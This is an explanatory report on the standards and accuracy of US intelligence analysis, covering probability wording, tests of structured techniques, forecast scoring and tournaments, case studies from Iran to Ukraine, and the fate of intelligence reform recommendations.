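| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
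| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The scales can give different impressions of the same probability. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps, presumably to discourage arguments over borderline figures, so it has no term for 37%. Both scales call a danger "remote" whether its probability is 1% or 5%, a fivefold difference that matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to prepare for it.

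Still, numbers were an advance. The Defense Intelligence Agency had experimented with percentages in 1976, according to a CIA journal. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, the drafters explained their vocabulary without figures, writing only that words from "probably" to "almost certainly" meant a better than even chance, according to the extract on cyberwar.nl (2012).

ODNI also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which concerns the evidence behind a judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two.

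The ICD 203 probability terms help only if readers understand them as intended. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the terms on 924 people in 2019. With no guide to the numbers, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. When the researchers put the range in brackets after each term, the figure rose to 66%. Letting people click to see the full table made no substantial difference.

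### Cuts and disputes in 2025 and 2026

The text of ICD 203 has changed little since 2015, though later amendments required annual training in the standards and made ODNI's ombuds the head of a network across the agencies. ODNI, the organisation behind the rules, has changed far more. Its staff fell from about 2,000 in January 2025 to about 1,300 by mid-June 2026. By late July it had little more than half its original staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Days later the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a fifth and "near final" round of dismissals, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026).

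In June 2026 ODNI put Ruger, whose job included directing the evaluation programme and supervising the ombuds, on administrative leave. The next DNI has tried to rehire some of the dismissed staff, but that alone does not restore the review of papers.

Political appointees have also used the standards as grounds for closing an office. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a long-range forecast every four years. In its *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation, ODNI accused the group of violating tradecraft standards in its latest draft to promote a political agenda, but did not identify the standards or the offending passages. Gabbard's own team made this judgement and also objected that the draft ran counter to the President's priorities, although conflict with policy is not a reason to reject a paper under ICD 203.

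Relations between ODNI and the CIA also deteriorated. The Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that a feud had caused their collaboration to break down, particularly on analysis. Julia Curlee, who worked for the CIA and in Trump's White House, argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that dismissals and withdrawn security clearances are teaching analysts to stay silent. This is an opinion, though a plausible one, and an ombuds is of little use to analysts who expect to lose their jobs for complaining.

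### Can graders agree?

Evaluators can tell whether reports have improved only if different raters give the same report similar marks. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested this in 2019. Fifteen raters marked 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria based on ICD 203. The reliability of individual marks was poor, even though the raters had trained together and compared their marking beforehand. Averaged marks were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three raters for each report.

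Averaging marks from several raters makes them more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. Reliability runs from 0, when marks are all noise, to 1, when they contain no noise. If one rater's marks have reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent raters has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.4, three raters would reach about 0.67 and five about 0.77. An agency that relies on one grader per paper could easily mistake a change of grader for a change in quality.

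Analysts may not use the scale consistently. One experienced analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief, recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the ICD 203 framework. By this account, analysts found the seven-point scale cumbersome and preferred a plain "likely" or "unlikely". This is one person's memory rather than a count, but the writer also explains "quite unlikely" as less than 30% of the time, a range that covers two of the official bands and part of a third. The scale was meant to remove this kind of ambiguity.

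### Testing analysis of competing hypotheses

Structured analytic techniques spread through training courses in the same years, encouraged by the Act's requirement for alternative analysis. Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce assessed them in 2016 for RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government. They found that the agencies had expanded their use of the techniques without systematically checking whether they worked. In a small pilot, papers that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications. This is evidence that practice changed, but not that the papers were right more often.

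The most prominent technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA officer Richards Heuer devised to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. Analysts list hypotheses across the top of a grid and evidence down the side, then rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. They drop items that fit every hypothesis equally well, add up only the evidence against each hypothesis, and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check how much the result depends on a few items and list future events that might change it.

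The scoring rule discards useful information. If four reports strongly support hypothesis A and have no bearing on B, while a fifth counts strongly against A and slightly against B, the rule ranks B above A. The grid also leaves out base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before the evidence arrived.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts in a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. A randomly assigned half took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it, while the others worked as they liked and took the course afterwards.

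The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population, which ranged from 5% to 45%, and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as social media use, was in each tribe. Using Bayes' theorem and treating the characteristics as independent, the researchers calculated a 46% chance that the man belonged to the Conda tribe and a 31% chance that he belonged to the next most likely tribe.

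| | With ACH | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Identified all 12 characteristics as relevant | 92% | 68% |
| Checked how much the answer depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% (of the 16 that researchers could judge) |

The ACH group was more thorough in some ways but hardly more successful. The groups were small, so on the first measure alone, the effect of ACH could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29. The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Estimates from analysts using ACH differed from the calculated probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but even the end of the 95%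 confidence interval most favorable to ACH is a reduction in error of only about two points.

Simple arithmetic helped far more. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. Adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures from all 50 analysts cut it by 61%.

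Only five of the 25 analysts ranked the tribes solely by the evidence against them, and most also counted supporting evidence, so a defender of ACH could argue that they did not really use it. But agencies need a technique that works after the training they actually give, and following ACH more strictly would have meant ignoring more of the evidence.

A better objection is that the task was artificial. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a technique that fails on a well-defined problem should succeed on an ambiguous one. But one purpose of ACH is to make analysts think of hypotheses they would otherwise miss, and in this experiment the researchers supplied all four hypotheses. An analyst in 2002 who had listed "Saddam is bluffing" in a grid might have benefited in a way this experiment could not detect.

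Other experiments have also found little or no benefit from ACH. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants evidence of varying reliability and found no advantage for those using the technique. An earlier study of 24 people, which Dhami and colleagues summarise, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those without analytic experience.

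Training can improve forecasts, however. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes a series of forecasting tournaments in which less than an hour of instruction improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. The agencies had made analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) a standard part of training before anyone had tested it as carefully.

### Iran's nuclear programme, 2007

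In November 2007, five months after ODNI issued ICD 203, the agencies completed an NIE on Iran's nuclear programme. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. In 2005 they had been highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. The drafters set the old and new judgements side by side, as ICD 203's standard on explaining changes required.

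Critics objected mainly to the presentation. The drafters defined the weapons programme in a footnote as design work and secret uranium activities, which excluded Iran's declared enrichment. Enrichment is the hardest part of making a bomb, and it was continuing. Henry Kissinger complained that readers would take the headline to mean the danger had passed. George W. Bush wondered in his memoirs whether the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard to avoid repeating their mistake on Iraq.

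The NIE's central judgement, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, has held up fairly well. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a bomb before the end of 2003. It found that some activities continued afterwards, but saw no credible sign of any after 2009. The NIE had partly allowed for an incomplete halt, because the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme.

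ICD 203 is hard to credit for this, because new intelligence had reached the agencies in 2007 and they might have changed their minds under the old rules. The estimate also broke a rule that ODNI added in 2015, which banned stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The drafters had judged "with moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would be able to make enough uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015.

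### The fall of Kabul, 2021

President Biden announced in April 2021 that American troops would leave Afghanistan. In May the agencies still thought Kabul would probably not come under serious pressure until late in the year, according to a White House account published in 2023. By late June, officials were telling reporters that the government might fall six to twelve months after the withdrawal. On 11 August Reuters quoted an official who said intelligence now suggested that the Taliban could isolate Kabul within 30 days and perhaps take it within 90. The Taliban entered the city four days later.

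The agencies were right about the direction but badly wrong about the speed. If the official had meant an even chance of collapse within 90 days, with the same risk each day, the chance of collapse within four days would have been about 3%. But the official said only that the city "could" fall within 90 days, which no outcome could prove wrong, and a fall in four days is also a fall within 90. The figures also came from leaks, so they are weak evidence of whether the underlying papers met the standards.

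The speed of the collapse was harder to forecast because surrenders encouraged more surrenders. A garrison commander had little reason to hold out if the neighbouring garrison was making a deal. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an American watchdog, later blamed the army's collapse above all on the decision to withdraw troops and contractors, which destroyed morale. Its review covered why Afghan forces gave way, not how intelligence analysts had reasoned. The State Department's review dealt mostly with the department's own planning and the evacuation.

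### The invasion of Ukraine, 2022

From late 2021 American officials warned that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine, and in February 2022 it attacked. Many allies had been sceptical. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be too damaging to Russia. Analysts had made a similar mistake about Sadat in 1973. The Americans avoided this mistake, but they had exceptionally good information about Russian plans, so their success may owe more to intelligence collection than to rules about analysis.

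They were much less successful at forecasting the war itself. Before the invasion, the press reported that General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told lawmakers Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian troops never took the city. In March the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Scott Berrier, told senators that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, acknowledged the agencies had also failed to foresee how badly the Russian army would perform.

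The State Department's intelligence bureau seems to have done better. According to a profile of the bureau by Dylan Matthews in Vox (2024), it had survey evidence that Ukrainians were determined to resist, and it expected them to fight harder than other agencies predicted. If so, useful evidence was available from surveys that measured morale.

In May 2022 Senator Angus King pressed Berrier and Haines about misjudging the will to fight in two countries within a year. Officials had overestimated Afghan soldiers' willingness to fight, and six months later they underestimated Ukrainians'. Some analysts may have overcorrected after the fall of Kabul, although no published evidence establishes this. A rule to be more pessimistic about American partners would have made the second error worse. The agencies began an internal review of how they assess will to fight, but have not published the results.

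### Method and expertise

Critics mainly worry that time spent on method leaves less time for learning about a country. *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* (Mattis, 2016) argues that analysts cannot use a generic technique to work out what a report from inside a foreign government means. They need to know the country and how the report reached them. Since the 1980s, about half of the CIA's analysts have had less than five years' experience. Mattis accepts the need for a few basic standards but thinks the benefits of further work on method fall off quickly.

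A contributor to The Cipher Brief defends the standards, arguing that they distinguish intelligence agencies from the commercial services now competing for officials' attention. Readers have grounds to trust analysts who must show their sources and reasoning, and the writer wants similar rules for papers produced with AI. But the writer also warns that tradecraft can become a performance that doesn't serve readers' needs.

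The evidence favours a narrower set of rules than the agencies adopted. Describing sources, stating assumptions and using agreed probability terms take fairly little time and let others find mistakes. The case for ACH is much weaker, because the method takes longer and has not improved accuracy in tests. That does not prove Mattis right about expertise, since neither the critics nor the defenders have compared analysts given extra training in methods with analysts who spent the same time studying their subject.

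Mattis also points out that good analysis cannot help a leader who ignores it. *After Good Faith* (Curlee 2026) gives a recent example from the war with Iran. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, and Pentagon war games had assumed this for decades. The administration still underestimated the danger, Iran closed the strait, and the US military could not reopen it.

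## What happens when intelligence forecasts are scored?

In 1955, American intelligence agencies began checking their estimates against events, but they gave up about seven years later. Researchers who have since scored forecasts have found that some analysts were more accurate than their critics supposed, and that training, teamwork and simple arithmetic could improve forecasts further. Agencies have adopted few of these methods.

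### The validity studies

From 1952, Sherman Kent's office wrote post-mortems, which were originally lists of what the drafters of an estimate had not known. One of the first followed an estimate of how an embargo or blockade would affect Communist China. The drafters found they knew little about the Chinese economy, and the Director of Central Intelligence assigned people to find out more. In a memoir printed in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), Kent called this a fast start. But later lists became a chore, and none of them tried to establish whether an estimate had been right.

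In April 1955 the agency heads asked for validity studies. Some months after an estimate appeared, or when a new one replaced it, analysts would compare its judgements with what had happened. By 1962 they had completed about 150 studies covering more than 200 estimates. Most had a summary of a page or two that sorted judgements into right, wrong and too early to tell. The studies gave no counts or percentages, and the analysts seem to have had no common standard for what was right.

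Most of the studies found the main judgements sound, although the agencies were grading their own work. For example, an estimate on Spain had correctly predicted that Franco would keep power. Another had given a "somewhat better than even chance" of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months. When none came, the reviewers called the estimate incorrect, treating a forecast close to 50% as a firm prediction. If the drafters meant 55%, their Brier score was about 0.30, only slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50%.

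A longer study in 1958 was more useful. Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, reviewed more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union written since 1950. He thought most of their judgements were sound but found three serious errors. The estimators had missed the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955 and the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956. He traced the most important errors to a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc would change, but he didn't think he had found a recurring error that analysts could correct. In 1962 the same office judged that missiles in Cuba would be inconsistent with Soviet practice.

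Kent was "much relieved" when the agency heads let the studies lapse. His staff often had nothing to check an old estimate against except a newer estimate. In the 1970s officials tried again and kept a running score of political forecasts for a year. Half of the events never reached a clear outcome. Many of the other forecasts either came true in a different form from the one predicted or described something that was almost certain to happen.

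### Smith's case against keeping score

Abbot Smith (1969) explained in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* why he had given up on a full count. By then the agencies had produced at least 25,000 judgements. Most were so easy that even a 95% success rate would mean little, like the batting average of a professional baseball team playing amateurs. Many others could never be checked. Estimators often wrote about what would follow if the United States took some action that it then never took. An estimate might also prompt a policy that stopped its prediction from coming true.

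He was also unsure how to grade uncertain wording. He took "probable" to mean about 60 or 65%, and wondered whether such an estimate was 60% wrong if the event did not happen. He did not think a tally would matter much to senior readers, who judged all estimates by the two or three that affected them.

Several of these problems already had solutions. The Brier score, published in 1950, gives a 60% forecast 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, and a lower average over many forecasts means greater accuracy. Scorers can check a sample instead of 25,000 judgements, choose the important ones before anyone knows the outcomes, and drop conditional forecasts whose conditions never arise. Forecasts that change policy are harder to score, because no one can observe what would have happened without them.

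Smith then ran his own test by listing the main new Soviet weapons, and concluded that none had appeared in 15 or 20 years without being forecast in an estimate first. But because he started from weapons that did appear, his test ignored false alarms, and an office that predicted every conceivable weapon would have passed it perfectly. He also counted as a success a heavy bomber force that estimators began forecasting in 1951 because they had seen a single aircraft, of a type never seen again.

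### Words and numbers

Forecasts can be scored only if their meaning is clear. In 1951, Kent found that his colleagues meant very different odds by "a serious possibility". He and another board member, Max Foster, then drew up a table of likelihoods. Their first version had 11 grades, but they decided this was more precise than the evidence allowed. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) gives the version with five grades.

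| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent wanted to keep "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds no one could judge. His opponents, whom he called "poets", thought exact language made writers look silly and that many readers would miss the distinctions anyway. Kent admitted they had a point about readers. He gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate and tried to win over colleagues one at a time. He had limited success even in his own office, since Smith's 60 or 65% for "probable" is at the very bottom of Kent's range. Wark's survey the same year, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found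 general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) went further in January 1976 and put percentages in some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C to show confidence in the sources. Marchio found that the agency surveyed 750 readers and got 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages but had little enthusiasm for the letters, which the agency dropped. It kept using percentages until at least August 1977, by which time several senior supporters had left. A 1977 CIA study, based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, found little concern about the usual practice of using words instead of percentages.

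The DIA's trial tested how readers liked numerical probabilities and did little to check their accuracy. A former analyst told Marchio that the agency did not consistently track how its judgements turned out. Without that feedback, analysts could not learn whether events they called 80% likely happened 80% of the time.

### The Canadian forecasts

Analysts in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the government, attached numbers to their forecasts. David Mandel, a government research psychologist, explained in *Policy Options* that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10, for example, and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 of these forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from ordinary reports on the Middle East and Africa rather than an experiment.

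The forecasts were well calibrated and showed very good discrimination, meaning that analysts gave much higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not. The stated probabilities accounted for about 76% of the variance in outcomes. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The problem was worse on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policy. People investigating an intelligence failure would probably never find this underconfidence, because they start from a surprise and ask why analysts were too sure.

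A consistent bias of this kind is easy to correct. One common formula replaces a stated probability *p* with *p*ᵃ/(*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ). If *a* is 2, a forecast of 80% becomes 94%, 20% becomes 6%, and 50% stays the same. Mandel and Barnes found that recalibrating the forecasts substantially reduced underconfidence. Readers of a report could do this without analysts changing how they work. But they would have to keep checking that the correction was still right, because analysts who heard about it might become bolder, and the same formula would then make their forecasts overconfident.

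Mandel and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that intelligence training warns analysts about overconfidence and almost ignores underconfidence. They fear that such warnings just make everyone more hesitant. This is a reasonable worry about the reforms that followed the Iraq failure, though the Canadian results can't show that American analysts were underconfident too.

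The Canadian results may also overstate the analysts' skill. In an earlier study, Tetlock had found that political experts forecast poorly. But in *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned against comparing the two groups, because Tetlock's experts had answered questions set by researchers, while the Canadian analysts chose what to predict. An earlier report on the Canadian project, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), covered 1,422 forecasts for which the researchers could establish an outcome. If outcomes are clearer on easy questions, leaving out forecasts with unclear outcomes will make the analysts look more skilled than they are.

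### Reports against a prediction market

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) launched a secret prediction market for staff at its agencies in 2010. Thousands of people joined and several hundred traded regularly, using points instead of money.

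*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared this market with 41 reports written between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so the researchers turned passages into 99 questions and posted these on the market. Five experienced analysts then read the reports and judged what probability they implied for each question. On average, the market's probabilities were about 11 percentage points closer to the outcome than those the analysts inferred from the reports.

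The study's design may explain part of the gap. Analysts sometimes read a report months after publication and had to say what it implied as written, but the researchers compared their answers with the market price on the day they read it. Traders therefore had newer information than the reports contained. The researchers tried to allow for this by also asking analysts to adjust each report's forecast for later events.

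The readers' own forecasts make the result harder to interpret. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the market's before they read a report and slightly more accurate afterward. Because the readers worked alone, this counts against the idea that the market won by combining many opinions. It also suggests that the reports contained useful information but expressed their conclusions badly. On 22 of the 83 questions that two or more readers judged, their interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points.

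### The forecasting tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament. University-led teams gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. It randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to test which ones improved their forecasts.

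*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, which is hard to explain by luck. They scored higher than the others on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and revised their forecasts more often.

The short probability training described in the previous section improved accuracy, as did working in teams that shared information and debated their reasons. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

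The project also picked the top 2% of forecasters each year and put them in teams together. About 70% of these "superforecasters" kept that standing the following year, which suggests that past scores can identify good forecasters. However, they also had better teammates than everyone else, so it is unclear how much of their continued success was due to ability.

The last improvement was statistical. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, averaged the results, and then pushed the average away from 50%. If two people start at even odds and each finds separate evidence that makes an event three times as likely as not, both will forecast 75%, and the average will also be 75%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would put the odds at nine to one, or 90%. The adjustment is meant to account for this combined evidence. It would be a mistake if both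 people had relied on the same source, as the Iraq analysts did with Curveball.

The project also ran prediction markets. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. In one kind of market, traders could deal only when someone else offered a suitable price, as on a stock exchange. In the other, a computer always quoted a price and moved it after each trade by a fixed formula. The markets with computer-quoted prices were more accurate. They also suit an intelligence agency, where a specialised question may attract only a few traders.

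A 2015 comparison by Seth Goldstein and colleagues found that the project's Brier score was about a third lower than that of the agencies' own market on shared questions. The comparison used the project's most successful way of combining forecasts, and the market's traders mostly took part alongside their normal jobs. The result is therefore better evidence about good methods of combining forecasts than about the value of secret information, although newspapers reported that the project's amateurs had beaten professionals with access to secrets.

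### Why agencies adopted so little

Prediction markets had a bad reputation in Washington before ODNI started its own. In 2003 the Defense Department cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East after senators accused it of inviting bets on terrorism. Marchio reports that legal concerns about people profiting from their forecasts delayed the agencies' use of markets. ODNI's market avoided that problem by using points instead of money. It closed in 2020.

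Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security officials to find out why the prediction market had not been widely adopted. Some officials distrusted crowds or numerical probabilities, but the researchers thought bureaucratic obstacles mattered more. The market stayed separate from the normal process for writing reports. Analysts gained little by trading, and managers could ignore a price that disagreed with a finished paper.

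Britain opened a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. They used only public information, which made it easier for people outside the intelligence agencies to join. Officials will evidently use such a platform, but the government has not published scores that would show how accurate the forecasts were or whether ministers' briefings improved.

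Scoring also threatens the people who would have to introduce it. Without scores, a manager can defend an office's record by pointing to its successes, as Kent and Smith did. This may be one reason why, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence organisations do not routinely track their accuracy.

By 2016, however, ODNI was checking the accuracy of key judgements in its yearly review of analysis. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, said that the agency also tracked its judgements and that its accuracy rates resembled baseball fielding percentages, which are usually well above 90%. Smith's objection applies here, since a high percentage means little to outsiders unless they know how hard the questions were.

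### Easy questions, distant events and gaming

Scorers can allow for difficulty by comparing analysts with a simple rule. If coups occur in 5% of country-years, someone who forecasts 5% every time will get a Brier score of about 0.048, which looks excellent but takes no skill. An analyst who scores 0.040 on the same cases has reduced the error by about 16%, which is a much better measure of what the analyst added.

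A more serious limitation is that forecasts of distant events take years to score. Most tournament questions closed within a year, but governments also need forecasts to plan weapons that take a decade to build. Agencies can score forecasts of earlier signs, but a good record on those may not carry over to the main question. They can also wait to score the original forecast. The 1960s forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were precise enough for Albert Wohlstetter to check years later, and they turned out to share one mistaken assumption. That was useful to learn, though too late for the original readers.

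Analysts could also game the scores. Reporting honest probabilities gives an analyst the best Brier score on average, but not the best chance of winning a prize for first place. If five independent events each have a 60% chance, someone who says 100% every time has about an 8% chance of a perfect score. If enough rivals make different sets of extreme guesses, one of them will probably beat the honest forecaster. Agencies can avoid this problem by rewarding long-run averages instead of annual winners. They should also have someone else choose the questions, because cautious analysts will avoid the difficult ones.

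*Value of precision*, which Friedman, Tetlock and others published in 2018, tested the "poets'" objection that a figure such as 63% claims more precision than anyone has. It used 888,328 forecasts from the tournament. When the researchers rounded the numbers into broad categories like those that American analysts use, the forecasts became less accurate, so the extra detail was meaningful. This is strong evidence for using numbers on tournament questions, but it doesn't show that analysts could be as precise about a country's politics ten years ahead.

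### Better forecasts or a better record?

None of this research shows that keeping score makes people more accurate. The tournament's organisers scored everyone, including the volunteers who received no training, and the Canadian study also had no unscored group for comparison. Weather forecasters are unusually well calibrated, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* links confidence in forecasts to how often people get feedback. This makes a benefit from scoring plausible, but an analyst who waits two years for an outcome gets far less practice than someone who forecasts rain every day.

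A record of past accuracy is useful even if it never changes how analysts think. The Good Judgment Project used past scores to decide whose forecasts deserved more weight, and readers could use the Canadian scores to correct for underconfidence. A count of how many earlier dissents had proved correct could have helped Israeli commanders weigh one analyst's warning about Hamas in July 2023.

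## Which features of a review lead to change?

Scoring forecasts can show whether they have improved, but it changes nothing unless someone acts on the results. Officials ignored most of the recommendations for reforming American intelligence in the 1990s. The few reviews that did change the agencies usually had a powerful sponsor, and a war or public anger often made it harder to do nothing. These conditions tended to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered most.

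### What became of 340 recommendations

Amy Zegart, the political scientist who also criticised the Cuba estimate, made the most careful count in *Spying Blind* (2007). She looked for unclassified studies of the CIA, the FBI, the wider intelligence community or American counterterrorism that appeared between January 1991 and September 2001. She started with 14 reform studies listed by congressional investigators, dropped seven, including the Rumsfeld Commission's and Jeremiah's, whose full reports are secret, and added five. Of the final 12, six came from bipartisan commissions, three from think tanks and three from government bodies.

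Zegart left out recommendations that proposed no practical step, dealt narrowly with saving money, or had outcomes she could not determine. Of the 514 that remained, 340 concerned intelligence. She used at least two sources for each recommendation, drawing on government documents and interviews with people who had worked on the studies or in the affected agencies. If the sources disagreed, she recorded the answer that showed more progress.

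By the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials had fully carried out 35 of the 340 recommendations (10%) and partly carried out 30 (9%). They had carried out seven to an unknown extent and done nothing about the other 268 (79%). Several of the 35 were only requests for further study.

Four of the studies reported in 2000 or 2001, too late for officials to do much before the attacks. They supplied 42 of the 340 recommendations. But even if officials ignored all 42, they also ignored 226 of the other 298, or 76%. Double counting is a bigger problem. Ninety-four recommendations concerned coordination, and Congress could reject several studies' versions of the same idea at once by refusing to give the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) more power. The 268 failures therefore reflect fewer than 268 separate decisions.

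Critics also asked whether Zegart was judging the 1990s with hindsight. She replied in a blog post, *9/11* (2007), that the studies came before the attacks and that 84% of their recommendations dealt with four problems that investigators later blamed: poor information sharing, weak coordination, unclear priorities and too few human sources. This answers the charge of hindsight well, but it does not show that the reforms would have prevented the attacks. A thesis from the Belfer Center found that reform studies repeatedly call for more centralisation, a stronger chief, better analysis and better congressional oversight, which is advice so broad that it would seem prescient after almost any failure. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, a reply to an article by Zegart, questions whether the agencies needed reorganising at all, since they had given accurate strategic warning of the terrorist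 threat.

Zegart blames three lasting obstacles to change. People inside agencies cling to their routines, elected officials gain little from fighting over how agencies work, and any new law needs the agreement of the President and several majorities in Congress. In the late 1990s, for example, George Tenet ordered that officers serve in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks. Every agency ignored him, including the CIA, which he ran. As Director of Central Intelligence, he controlled less than 20% of the intelligence budget, so he had little power to punish the others.

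### Promises and report cards

Officials were much more receptive to reviews after the 2001 attacks and the Iraq failure. In June 2005, three months after the WMD Commission reported on Iraq, the administration endorsed 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations, according to the White House's *Bush Administration Implements WMD Commission Recommendations* (2005). It promised to study three more and rejected one, which is secret. The commissioners had made agreement easier by proposing very little that needed a new law.

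But endorsing a recommendation does not ensure that agencies will carry it out. The President gave most of the work to the new Director of National Intelligence (DNI), whose office, ODNI, then reported on its own progress. The commissioners had worried that reform would falter, and according to the White House (2005) reply to each recommendation, they wanted a council of the agencies' main customers and a stronger President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to monitor it. Nobody seems to have published an independent count of how many of the 70 recommendations the agencies carried out.

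After the 9/11 Commission closed in August 2004, its members carried on as a private group with a tiny staff, according to Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006). In the 9/11 Public Discourse Project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005), they themselves graded progress on all 41 of their recommendations. They gave one A, 12 Bs, nine Cs, 12 Ds and five Fs, and marked two as incomplete.

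The grades suggest that creating an office is easier than changing how people work. The former commissioners gave Bs for the new DNI and the National Counterterrorism Center, but Ds for sharing information across government and for giving officials reasons to share it. Congress got a D for reforming its oversight of intelligence and an F because it kept the total intelligence budget secret.

The former commissioners were also lobbying. They gave an F for handing out homeland security money without regard to risk, but promised to raise it to an A if a pending House provision passed. They were grading progress on their own recommendations by their own standards, so their grades aren't directly comparable with Zegart's 10%. A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2006) reviewed progress by theme instead of item by item, so it has no comparable count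 either.

### Four successes in 14 studies

Zegart's obstacles were always present, so they cannot explain why some reviews succeeded. Warner and McDonald (2005), in *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947*, compared 14 official studies and judged that only four had achieved substantial success:

- the Dulles Report of 1949, on the young CIA;
- the Schlesinger Report of 1971, on the cost and management of intelligence;
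- the Church Committee's report of 1976, on abuses by the agencies;
- the 9/11 Commission's report of 2004.

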